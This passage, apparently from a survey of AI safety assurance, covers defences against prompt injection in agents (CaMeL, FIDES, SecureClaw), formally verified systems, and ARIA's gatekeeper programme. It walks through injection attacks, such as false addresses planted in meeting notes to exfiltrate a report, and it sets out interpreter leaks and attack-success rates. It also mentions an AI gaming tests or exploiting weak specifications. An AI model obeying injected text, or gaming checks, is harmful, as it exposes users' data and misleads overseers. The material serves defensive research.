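- The quarantined model reads untrusted data and extracts values from it, such as a name or a date. It has no tools.
- The interpreter is conventional software that runs the program and calls the tools. It records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before every action.

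A policy is a small function that developers write for a tool. It receives the proposed action and the records attached to the action's inputs, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. According to TechSpot, the interpreter can block a doubtful action or ask the user to confirm it.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks the agent to send a project report to Bob, at the address in Tuesday's meeting notes. The privileged model writes a program with four steps:

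1. Read the meeting notes.
2. Have the quarantined model find Bob's email address in the notes, and accept only text in the form of an email address.
3. Read the project report.
4. Email the report to the address from step 2.

The model writes all four steps before any software opens the notes. When the program runs, the interpreter records that the address came from the notes, which several people can edit. It also records that only the user, Bob and Chen may read the report. The policy in this example allows an email only if every recipient may read everything in it. If the notes contain Bob's real address, the program sends the report.

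Suppose an attacker edits the notes to add an instruction to delete the user's files. The agent will not delete them, because the program contains no step that deletes anything. The instruction may confuse the quarantined model, but that model can only return a wrong address.

A false address is more dangerous, because the program would run exactly as written and send the report to the attacker. Separating the two models would not prevent this. CaMeL's policy check catches the error because the attacker is not among the report's permitted readers. The interpreter then refuses to send the report or asks the user for approval. If the address looks plausible and the user approves it after only a glance, the attacker receives the report.

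The check also passes if the false address is Chen's, because Chen may read the report. If the user had asked for a summary of the notes instead, the attacker could have put false statements into it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make the same point with an agent that emails a schedule to the user's boss, where an attacker who controls a calendar entry can change the email's content but not its recipient.

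A stricter policy could require every recipient's address to come from a trusted source. It would stop the email to Chen, but also the one to Bob's real address, because both addresses come from the notes. Developers have to choose a policy for each tool, and that choice determines how many useful tasks the agent can finish.

### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL's guarantee requires a trustworthy user request, tools that label their data correctly, and an interpreter that tracks and checks those labels correctly. Under these conditions, untrusted text cannot add an action to the program, and the interpreter performs an action only if the action's inputs satisfy the policy. The guarantee therefore covers the order of actions (control flow) and the permitted movements of data (data flow).

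Untrusted text can still determine which branch of the program runs. If the program replies only when an email mentions a deadline, the sender controls whether a reply goes out. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found an extreme case when they ran CaMeL with its policies switched off. The task was to follow the instructions in a file, and the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool. Whoever controlled the file could choose any action.

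The specification gap remains. Even with the guarantee, the notes can be false and a careless policy can allow harm. The guarantee holds whatever the privileged model is trying to achieve, so it gives no assurance about the model's aims. If the model misunderstood the request or pursued an aim of its own, it could write a harmful program, and only the policy could block it.

The first condition can fail when a user pastes text from a website into a request, because CaMeL treats the whole request as trusted. Tallam and Miller (2025), who work for the security company SentinelAI, raise this problem in *Operationalizing CaMeL*. They also note that a summary in CaMeL's output can repeat an attacker's instruction to the user, who may then carry it out.

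### Leaks in the interpreter

Garby and colleagues examined the third condition and found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. In a simplified version of one example, a program sets a variable to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a secret account balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when the program makes that change. If the balance is high, the variable stays public, and anyone who receives it can tell that the balance isn't low.

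A second leak comes from the loop that lets the privileged model rewrite a program after an error. The data-flow tracking does not cover this loop. Each failed attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and enough attempts can reveal the whole secret. The interpreter also treated an untrusted value as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer text.

Developers can repair such faults one at a time, but CaMeL came without a proof that no others remain. Tallam and Miller recommended a machine-checked proof of the kind that exists for some operating-system kernels. Garby and colleagues have since produced one for an alternative, a small programming language they designed called LLMbda, in which every operation passes on labels. They proved its properties in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Their main theorem is, roughly, that changing secret inputs does not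 change the probabilities of the public outputs. The theorem also holds for programs that a language model writes while the agent is running.

The theorem does not cover what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes. Developers must still label the data sources correctly and add checks to the sensitive tools.

### FIDES and narrower agents

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a related system developed by Microsoft researchers. FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people allowed to read both may read the result. For example, a report may be readable by the user, Bob and Chen, and a set of notes by the user, Chen and Dev. An email containing both can go to Chen but not to Bob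 or Dev.

CaMeL's privileged model plans everything in advance, whereas the planner in FIDES chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. To keep untrusted text away from the planner, FIDES stores it in variables and shows the planner only their names. Sometimes the next step depends on the hidden text, for example on whether any of three emails asks for a meeting. A quarantined model can then answer only "yes" or "no", which limits an attacker's influence to one bit. Choosing among 64 saved contacts would allow six bits, enough to select the wrong contact but not to introduce a new address. Even one bit can do harm if the question is whether to pay an invoice.

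Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can prevent forbidden direct copying of secret data. The proof does not cover what an observer could infer from the order in which the agent uses its tools. They considered a stronger property that would cover this, but enforcing it would block almost every public action after the agent has read anything secret.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, and recommend agents with narrower tasks. Once an agent has read untrusted input, they argue, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs that follow this rule to varying degrees, including CaMeL's. In a simpler one, a customer-service agent picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results. In another, the agent looks for invoices by giving each file to a separate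 model that can answer only "yes" or "no". An attacker can then get a malicious file counted as an invoice but cannot use it to change the answer for any other file.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. They run each task with and without injected instructions in the data. Published scores for CaMeL vary widely. Tallam and Miller gave its completion rate as 67% in 2025, but later tests on parts of the benchmark found much lower rates. In one test that Garby and colleagues cite, CaMeL completed 7 of the 21 Slack tasks.

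In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) compare their own system with an undefended agent and three other defences on the whole benchmark, but not with CaMeL. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL and Randori, an agent they wrote in LLMbda, on the 16 banking tasks with two recent models. *SPA* (2026) reports results for another agent with and without information-flow control, the general name for tracking labels and checking them before actions. The FIDES figures come from tests with GPT-4o, an older model, and the completion rates are averages over the four environments.

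| Test | System | Tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues | No defence | 84% | 152 |
| Costa and colleagues | Filter that removes unneeded tools | – | 20 |
| Costa and colleagues | FIDES with policies | 50% | 0 |
| Ma and Schmid | No defence | 70.1% | 198 of 629 |
| Ma and Schmid | SecureClaw | 60.8% | 4 of 629 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking | CaMeL without policies | 67–71% | 5 of 622 |
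| Garby and colleagues, banking | CaMeL with policies | 37.5% | 0 of 588 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking | Randori | 65–75% | 2 of 1,296 |
| *SPA* | Without flow control | 53% | 4 of 949 |
| *SPA* | With flow control | 29% | 0 of 949 |

On the banking tasks, CaMeL's policies reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half and prevented only the last 1% or so of attacks. However, the benchmark understates what policies do. Garby and colleagues found that 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack need an action that the agent's program would never contain, so fixing the program in advance is enough to defeat them. Policies matter more when the attacker supplies false data, as with the address in the notes. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that such attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent, 23.1% against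 CaMeL's normal policies and never against its strict mode.

Test results with no successful attacks are weak evidence by themselves. Garby and colleagues calculate that stopping every attack in the 47 harder banking combinations supports a claim of only about 92% resistance. Confidence in CaMeL has to come mainly from the argument about its structure, with the tests as a check on the software.

AgentDojo's standard attacks have also become too weak to show much about a defence. *APPA* (2026) reports that frontier models now resist all of them without any added defence, so a model trained to resist injections can score as well as CaMeL on this benchmark. Newer benchmarks such as *AutoDojo* (2026) generate attacks instead of reusing a fixed set.

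CaMeL needs more computation than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, for the median task, CaMeL processed 2.82 times as many input tokens (words or word fragments) and produced 2.73 times as many output tokens. A filter that cleans the data before the agent reads it used about half as many input tokens as the undefended agent but 2.67 times as many output tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injections* claims similar or better security for this filter, but that result holds only for the attacks tested.

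### Recovering the lost tasks

Most of the lost tasks fail because a policy forbids what the user asked for. In the *SPA* tests, flow control stopped about 53% of the plans, usually because an untrusted value was about to enter a sensitive action. Some requests require this. For example, an agent cannot pay a bill in a file without using the amount and account number listed there.

Randori handles such requests with endorsement, which lets its program declare a particular untrusted value trustworthy. The language model must write the endorsement into the program before it sees any untrusted data. Endorsement recovered several tasks, but it also allowed both successful attacks on Randori. In each, the user asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file that the attacker had replaced. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement, the attack failed, but so did legitimate requests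 of the same kind, which only someone who knows what the bill should contain can distinguish from the attack.

Other tasks fail because labels spread too far. If a model reads one untrusted email and nine trusted ones, a cautious system marks its whole answer as untrusted, even if the answer came from the trusted ones. *Sightline* (2026) describes a method that estimates which inputs affected an output. In one AgentDojo test, it removed half of the needless labels, with a miss rate of 3.9%. Because the method can also remove a label that should have stayed, a guarantee that relies on it is only statistical.

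SecureClaw combines a high completion rate with few successful attacks. When an agent reads an invoice, a gateway keeps the original and gives the language model a reference number and a short summary. To send the invoice, the model proposes a complete request, including the recipient. A separate program checks that request against the policy, and another sends exactly the request that was approved. Changing the recipient afterwards cancels the approval. Ma and Schmid designed these checks to hold even if the software around the language model is entirely hostile, so they do not depend on the model behaving well. A policy that is too broad can still allow the wrong recipient.

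CaMeLoT, a tool by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks CaMeL's program before it runs. It converts the program into a diagram of all the orders in which its steps could occur, and a model checker searches the diagram for one that breaks a rule. One rule forbids sending messages to untrusted recipients, and another allows the agent to disconnect a computer from the network only after a person has approved it. If the search finds a violation, the privileged model receives a description of it and can rewrite the program before any tool acts. The diagram may include orders that could never happen, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents that work together.

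A company that adopts such a system has to write and maintain the policies. Tallam and Miller warn that an organisation with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They suggest letting low-risk reading proceed after a basic check, asking for a quick confirmation before changes to the user's own files, and requiring full checks and stronger approval for irreversible actions such as payments. Users would then approve fewer questions without reading them. Speed is also a concern, as they estimate that an agent examining ten emails one after another could take more than ten seconds.

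### What NIST's proof shows

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. NIST says the proof supports moving from securing an AI system once to monitoring and updating it continuously. If the proof covered every kind of defence, it would undermine CaMeL's claim to a guarantee.

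Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, gives the proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026). It adapts a result by the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's later version, which concerns the length of computer programs.

The argument starts from a set of forbidden prompts, which is infinite because adding harmless words to a forbidden prompt produces another forbidden prompt. For any number *n*, only finitely many programs are *n* bits or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits" is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

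Now suppose a checker could verify a proof of this statement for some *x*. A search program could try every prompt with every possible proof until the checker accepted one, then output that *x*. The program's length is a fixed number of bits plus the bits needed to write down *n*. If the fixed part takes 100,000 bits and *n* is one million, which takes 20 bits to write, the program is 100,020 bits long. It would then output a prompt that, according to the accepted proof, no program of up to a million bits can output, which is a contradiction. So for large *n*, a checker that accepts only true statements cannot confirm this statement for any prompt.

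Vassilev's proof does not support the conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The unprovable statement concerns the length of the programs that output a prompt, and a guardrail can block the prompt without proving that statement. For example, a system that accepts five harmless menu commands and rejects all other text has finite rules and blocks every harmful prompt. Perhaps no guardrail can block every harmful prompt while admitting every harmless one, but the proof does not address that claim.

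Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. This makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a table listing the right verdict for each is logically possible, but it would be too large for any computer to store.

Vassilev counts approval workflows and policy engines among guardrails, and so evidently means the result to cover designs like CaMeL. But in the example, CaMeL's interpreter compares one email address with a list of three readers. The interpreter does not classify text as harmful or harmless, and the wording of the notes does not affect the comparison. Gödel's theorem does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program makes this comparison correctly, just as it did not prevent verifiers from proving properties of the ACAS Xu networks.

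Vassilev is also mainly concerned with users who try to extract forbidden information through the prompt, a threat CaMeL does not protect against because it trusts the user. A developer who wants a chatbot to withhold weapon-making instructions still has to recognise requests for them, and experience suggests that attempts to do so will keep failing. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt-based attacks on agents succeeded close to 100% of the time.

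That record supports NIST's advice better than the theorem does. The advice is to search constantly for new attacks, update the guardrails against them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when one succeeds. It also applies to CaMeL, whose interpreter leaked secrets until someone found and fixed the leaks. CaMeL's policies also need review whenever the tools change. For example, if developers add a calendar tool that can invite outsiders, an invitation can carry text out of the organisation just as an email can, but the existing email policy will not check it.

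## ARIA's Safeguarded AI: proofs relative to a model of the world

CaMeL's guarantee covers events inside a computer, such as which address may receive an email. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up Safeguarded AI to obtain guarantees about what an AI system does to the world outside it. Any such guarantee depends on a mathematical model of that world. The programme's directors have since decided to work first on proofs about software, where an earlier American programme had already succeeded.

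### Attacking verified aircraft

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested whether software built with mathematical proofs could withstand professional attackers. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes its work on two aircraft: a small open-source quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

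The attackers first had six weeks with the original vehicles and full access to documents and source code. They connected to the quadcopter while it was flying, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

Engineers then replaced much of the quadcopter's software, producing about 80,000 lines of new code, and proved three properties:

- The software never reads or writes outside the memory set aside for a piece of data. Without this property, a 100-byte message copied into a 64-byte space could overwrite the next 36 bytes, and an attacker could use those bytes to run code.
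- The quadcopter discards every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
- Every valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually takes effect at the motor controller.

The third property is needed because a quadcopter that ignored all messages would satisfy the first two. It does not ensure that messages arrive, because an enemy can jam the radio.

The attackers had another six weeks with the new version, again with all the source code, and could not break in. But the new version was not yet complete. For example, only about 80% of the navigation between GPS waypoints worked.

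For the next, harder test, the engineers added an unverified camera application, running on Linux, to the computer that communicated with the ground. They separated it from the critical code with seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices). The attackers received administrator rights in the Linux partition, so they could run any code there. In six weeks, they neither got out of the partition nor disrupted the flight. During one flight, they destroyed the camera application from inside the partition, but everything needed for flying continued to work.

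Boeing's engineers arranged the helicopter's software in a similar way, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling. They later added a verified geofence. In a demonstration, neither malware loaded by a maintenance worker nor a camera infected before delivery could make the helicopter leave its permitted zone.

An engineer could replace the camera application with a neural network, and the proof would still protect the flight controls. But a mission that needed the camera would have failed. The tests also excluded physical access to the aircraft, and the researchers assumed the hardware worked correctly.

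### What the proofs cost

Fisher and colleagues compare several verified systems. The table gives a combined figure for program and proof where the original developers did not separate them.

| System | Program (lines) | Proof (lines) | Person-years | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 microkernel | 10,000 | 480,000 | 13 | 227 processor cycles per message, against 206 for an unverified kernel |
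| CompCert compiler | 42,000 together | – | 3 | programs run 7–12% slower than with ordinary optimisation |
| FSCQ file system | 24,000 together | – | under 5 | 80% of a comparable unverified system |
| CertiKOS hypervisor | 2,000 | 18,500 | 1 | less than 2 times slower on most tests |
| Quark web browser | 5,500 together | – | 0.5 | 24% slower |

Writing seL4 took two person-years, and proving it correct took eleven. The team spent another nine improving its proof tools. At eleven person-years for 10,000 lines, an equally thorough proof of the quadcopter's 80,000 lines would have taken 88 person-years. The HACMS engineers avoided this by proving weaker properties for most of the code and using a programming language that rules out memory errors.

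The effort verification takes also depends on how easily people can define correctness. A compiler's specification is short, requiring that the machine instructions it produces behave like the original program. A microkernel has no such concise specification, and Fisher and colleagues suggest this is one reason the seL4 microkernel took more effort to verify than the CompCert compiler.

The computer scientist John Regehr and his team tested CompCert and other C compilers with randomly generated programs and found 325 bugs. They spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found no errors in its verified middle part, while every other compiler they tested had bugs in that part. The bugs they found in CompCert were in an unverified part and in the developers' model of the hardware, which the proof assumed was correct.

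### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of assurance to an AI system's effects on the world. Its framework has three components. The world model, which earlier sections called the environment model, describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

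The guarantee can take the form P(harm | *M*) ≤ *ε*, where *M* is the world model. This means that if the model is right, the probability of harm is at most *ε*. The model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, be conservative.

Without a world model, a verifier can prove facts only about a network's outputs. For instance, a verifier could show that an ACAS Xu network orders a turn, but Bak and Tran needed equations of motion to find out whether the aircraft would come too close to each other.

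The AI system can remain a black box. It proposes an action, which goes ahead only if the verifier can show that the action is safe. ARIA calls this arrangement a gatekeeper.

One of the paper's examples is an AI system that translates old programs into a safer language. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to be free of certain types of vulnerability. The world model needs to describe only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Another example is an AI system that designs interventions to stabilise the climate. Its world model would have to predict how the climate responds to each one.

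Dalrymple and colleagues rank methods for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | 3: cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | No model needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
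| Specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties | Everything people might want, in every situation |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

They consider a verifier strong enough for their purposes only if it is in the top three levels. These all require at least a known limit on how much of the system's behaviour remains unchecked.

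Some world models have to include people, whose behaviour nobody can predict accurately. The paper suggests listing what a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the specification to hold in every case. Suppose a car needs two seconds to stop and its model assumes that pedestrians can move at up to 3 metres per second in any direction. The car must then allow for each pedestrian moving up to 6 metres in any direction before it stops. This assumption is easy to check, but it would make the car drive very slowly on a busy street.

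### How doubt about the model weakens the bound

Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most 1 in 10,000 if the model is right, and engineers estimate a 1% chance that the model is wrong. If they don't know what happens when the model is wrong, they have to assume that harm is certain in that case. The overall bound on the probability of harm is then 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0101, or about 1%.

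| Bound if the model is right | Chance that the model is wrong | Overall bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1.01% |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1.00% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% |

Making the proof 100,000 times stronger has almost no effect on the overall bound while the doubt about the model stays at 1%. The true risk may be much lower than the bound, but showing this requires other evidence. For example, if tests of a backup controller showed that a wrong model leads to harm at most one time in ten, the overall bound in the first row would fall to 0.11%. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system during operation for signs that the model is inaccurate, and having a backup ready.

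The safety guarantee also weakens over time. In the paper's simple example, the probability that a model is wrong at each step is at most *ε*, so a system proved safe for *n* steps has a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ of staying safe in reality. With one step per second and *ε* of one in a million, this lower bound is 99.6% after an hour, 92% after a day and 7% after 30 days. Operators can therefore approve a system for a short period and verify it again before extending the approval.

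A model may be wrong much more often about the plans an AI system chooses than about plans in general. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans and the model wrongly rates 10 dangerous ones as safe. A plan picked at random would have a 1% chance of being one of the 10. But if those 10 also appear to offer the greatest benefit, perhaps because they take a shortcut whose danger the model leaves out, the planner will always pick one of them. The model's average accuracy would not reveal this risk.

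*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works on learned world models, which AI systems use to predict the consequences of their actions. It similarly concludes that accurate predictions do not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory, planning or later updates can also lead to unsafe decisions.

Other researchers hope to make learned models easier to check. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent build a simplified symbolic model alongside its learned one and measure the error between the two. A verifier could then check the simplified model instead. The measured error would not show how far the learned model differs from the world.

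### From gatekeeper to proof tools

ARIA's programme started in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the lead author of the framework paper, and will run until the end of 2027. According to Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan was to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. These demonstrations would help build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

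The plan had three parts: tools for writing models and proofs, machine learning to train AI systems to use those tools, and applications. ARIA had set aside £18 million for the machine-learning part, which Dalrymple cancelled shortly before applications closed. He explains why in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025.

Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by the non-profit METR had also exceeded expectations. He now expected general models to acquire many of the necessary skills without ARIA's help. A specialised team therefore seemed much less valuable, and he thought he would probably not have selected any of the applicants. When ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they should not stop immediately, he agreed to stop, and the money went to the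 tools instead.

The evidence for this decision was indirect, because the METR data in the interview cover software research and development rather than proof. If general models are poor at proving programs correct, ARIA will have no specialised models of its own to use instead.

Relying on general models also removes a safeguard that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. They wanted to train a proof-writing AI only on mathematics and computer science and let it interact only with a proof checker. It would know little about the outside world and so have less opportunity to seek power. A frontier model knows a lot about the world, so the new plan depends more on checking the model's work.

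By May 2026, Nora Ammann had become programme director. She says the programme also changed course because an international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time. The programme therefore concentrates on making society more resilient to AI. It funds theory, software infrastructure, ways for people and AI to work together, governance research, and applications.

Cybersecurity comes first among the applications. Ammann argues that AI's growing ability to attack computers makes protection urgent. HACMS had already shown that verified software can withstand attackers. The main obstacle was the work the proofs required, which AI might reduce. Dalrymple added that results arrive faster in information technology than in other fields. His leading idea in November 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems used to communicate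 over dedicated wires and now often use the internet.

The change also alters the guarantee. The gatekeeper was meant to stop a powerful AI from taking harmful actions, while a verified firewall protects one target from any attacker, human or AI. The firewall doesn't restrict what the attacker does elsewhere, but it can be useful even if no AI company agrees to adopt a gatekeeper.

### Is AI making proof cheaper?

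AI suits this work because people don't have to trust it. A language model proposes a proof, and a small conventional program called a kernel checks every step. If the kernel rejects the proof, the model tries again. Failed attempts use computing time but do not make the final proof less reliable.

ARIA wants to rebuild the software around this cycle. Existing proof tools were made for people working with text files. Ammann describes a database where many AI agents could work in parallel. It would accept a statement as a theorem only with a valid proof. When an agent changed part of a program, the database would recheck only what the change affected. For systems too complicated for ordinary proofs, agents would search for certificates such as the barrier functions described in the section on taxiing.

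Most of the published evidence that AI can do this work comes from related tasks. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, which would take a person an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. This shows that AI can write large programs, but not that it can prove them correct. Her reading list also includes two 2025 papers on AI systems that write formal mathematical proofs, one of them at the level of mathematics olympiads. In olympiad problems, experts supply a short, precise statement to prove, whereas with a microkernel, people first have to work out what to prove.

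Neither Dalrymple's interview nor Ammann's thesis gives a measured cost for AI-verified software. Dalrymple said only that AI "may" make the HACMS approach faster and cheaper. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* expresses the same hope, suggesting that with AI's help, similar work on critical infrastructure might take far fewer years than Everest, a project to secure the software behind encrypted web connections.

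If AI had done 90% of the proof work for seL4, the total effort would have fallen from 13 person-years to 3.1. The real saving would probably have been smaller, because people would still have had to agree on the specification and check it.

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* names three obstacles to wider use: missing tools, high costs, and verified software that nobody adopts. AI could help with the first two. Many banks and government agencies, for example, still use programs in COBOL, an old language with many incompatible versions. Verifying such a program requires a mathematical definition of what each COBOL command does. AI could draft these definitions, but people or tests would have to confirm that they match the versions in use.

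Adoption depends on customers. Fisher and colleagues hoped that military agencies would require proofs, so that suppliers would learn the skills and later use them for products such as pacemakers. The US Senate Armed Services Committee has since directed the Secretary of Defense to develop a strategy in this area. The committee said that formal methods can prove that software has no exploitable vulnerabilities. As the CompCert bugs show, such a proof covers only the types of fault that the specification excludes, and it holds only if its assumptions are true.

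In June 2026, the research organisation RAND published a study of whether formal methods could "meaningfully" protect the systems on which AI runs, in the words of Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a discussion page named after the study. Any proof produced with these methods would cover the software around an AI model, such as the programs that control access to its weights, and not the model's answers.

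RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes data centres that could protect AI models from the most capable states. They would be divided into separate areas, with hardware that lets data pass in only one direction and verified rules for communication between areas. Operators would have limited connections and could not freely change their software. Most commercial services need more freedom in both, so the design may suit only the most sensitive uses.

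AI is also making attacks easier. RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026) warns that AI speeds up the discovery of vulnerabilities in ageing software, though defenders can use the same systems. Even if proofs become easier to produce, they may come too late if attackers find the flaw first. The paper proposes a series of expert meetings, each on a four-to-six-week cycle, to produce guidance for infrastructure operators.

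### Why trust moves to the specification

When a kernel checks the proof, nobody needs to read its 480,000 lines. People still need to read the specification and the assumptions, because the kernel cannot detect a specification gap. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in these two parts as AI takes over the proofs.

Suppose a water company asks an AI agent for a firewall that never passes on a message from an unauthorised sender. A program that blocks all messages satisfies this specification, so the kernel will accept the proof, but the pumps will receive no commands. The HACMS engineers ruled out such programs by also proving that valid messages take effect. A firewall that meets both requirements will still pass on messages from an attacker who has stolen an employee's credentials.

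A human programmer would know that the company wants working pumps, but an AI system in training may find the easiest program that passes. Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is much harder to exploit than ordinary tests, because a proof has to cover every case. An AI system could pass ten tests with a program that recognises those ten inputs and fails on everything else. A proof would rule this out. But the AI system can still exploit a bad specification, and a more capable system is more likely to find a way to do so.

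Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this danger. Engineers often replace a vague idea such as harm with something measurable, but a system that optimises the measurement may not reduce the harm. A hospital scheduling system that must keep average waiting times below two hours could do so by treating many minor cases quickly while a few seriously ill patients wait all day.

A simple limit on harm is hard to apply because some harm occurs even without the AI. Ammann suggests limiting harm relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. For the hospital, this would mean a limit on additional deaths. Someone still has to decide how many additional deaths are acceptable, and part of ARIA's governance research is about how the people affected can take part in such decisions.

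AI could also help with specifications by proposing them, criticising them, or finding situations where two versions give different results. The water company might notice the flaw in its first version as soon as it saw a simulation where the pumps received nothing. But if the same AI writes the specification, the proof and the explanation that people read, a misleading explanation could hide a dangerous rule. Ammann therefore acknowledges that the benefits still depend on how reliable and well aligned AI systems are, although the kernel removes the need to trust their proofs.

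*Subversion Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* describes how a proof based on a good specification can block attacks that nobody has thought of, as long as those attacks would have to violate a property in the specification. The quadcopter's developers did not need to list the ways someone might forge a message, because they had proved that the quadcopter discards every message without valid credentials.

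### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson doubts that proofs can provide strong guarantees about the physical world. He objects that nobody can model the world well enough, that the necessary data about its present state are missing, and that nobody can check a proof against reality. The framework paper, whose co-authors include Ammann and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, answers similar objections.

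The paper responds to the complexity objection by arguing that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. It adds that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write assumptions down, but it does not show that the resulting bound will be useful, since a 1% chance that the model is wrong is enough to raise the bound from 0.01% to 1%.

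The paper also argues that an AI system could be a serious danger only if it could plan reliably, which would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This does not follow, because an attacker only needs to predict the results of one plan well enough for it to work, while a safety proof has to cover every action that the gatekeeper might approve. The attacker's model might also be a neural network that nobody can interpret.

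The evidence settles this dispute only for some systems. HACMS showed that engineers can model a computer well enough for software proven secure to keep out skilled attackers, and the equations of a power grid are well known. No one has shown anything comparable for an economy or a human body. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal but describes them as still difficult to build.

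Dickson illustrates the problem of missing data with the task of proving that an arbitrary piece of DNA is harmless. He suggests that this would require simulating whole human bodies, with some 36 trillion cells each, for years. The framework paper concedes much of his point. Even a perfect model of physics could not show whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that have to come from observation. The paper therefore recommends cautious estimates from data, which would replace the certainty of a physical proof with a statistical claim.

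One reader called Dickson's example a straw man because the proposal he was criticising concerned narrower questions. The framework paper, for example, mentions DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and engineers could prove that it never makes anything on the list. The proof would not require simulating a body, but the machine could still make a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

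Omohundro had earlier claimed more than this. *Provably safe systems* (2023), which he wrote with the physicist Max Tegmark, describes an attack in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it and spread it with drones. It claims that provably safe infrastructure could stop the attack at every stage. A biochemical design AI, for example, would produce only designs that were provably safe for humans. Dickson's objection applies to that plan, which would require proofs about the human body, but not to the list of forbidden sequences.

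Dickson is right that mathematics alone cannot show that a physical machine matches its model. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. They suggest building systems up from simple sensors, memory and processors whose designs have been proved against the laws of physics. These parts would reveal tampering or erase their secret keys in response to it. The proofs would still apply only if the factory built each part as designed.

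Engineers can test that assumption even though they cannot prove it. They can inspect samples from the factory, attack finished devices and watch for readings that contradict the model, as HACMS did with its attackers and Regehr did with his random programs. Another problem arises when one organisation relies on another's proof. If a supplier gives a power company a verified firewall, the company needs evidence that the program on its own machine is the one the supplier verified. Ammann lists this among the problems ARIA's programme still has to solve.

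## Frontier language models: assurance by testing after training

ARIA now expects frontier language models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to write many of its proofs. Nobody has a comparable proof about how those models behave. Their developers work empirically and on a very large scale. They train a model, find out what it can do, and then look for evidence that people can use it safely.

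### From training to repair

A developer starts by training a network on a huge collection of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover the resulting abilities after training rather than designing them in advance.

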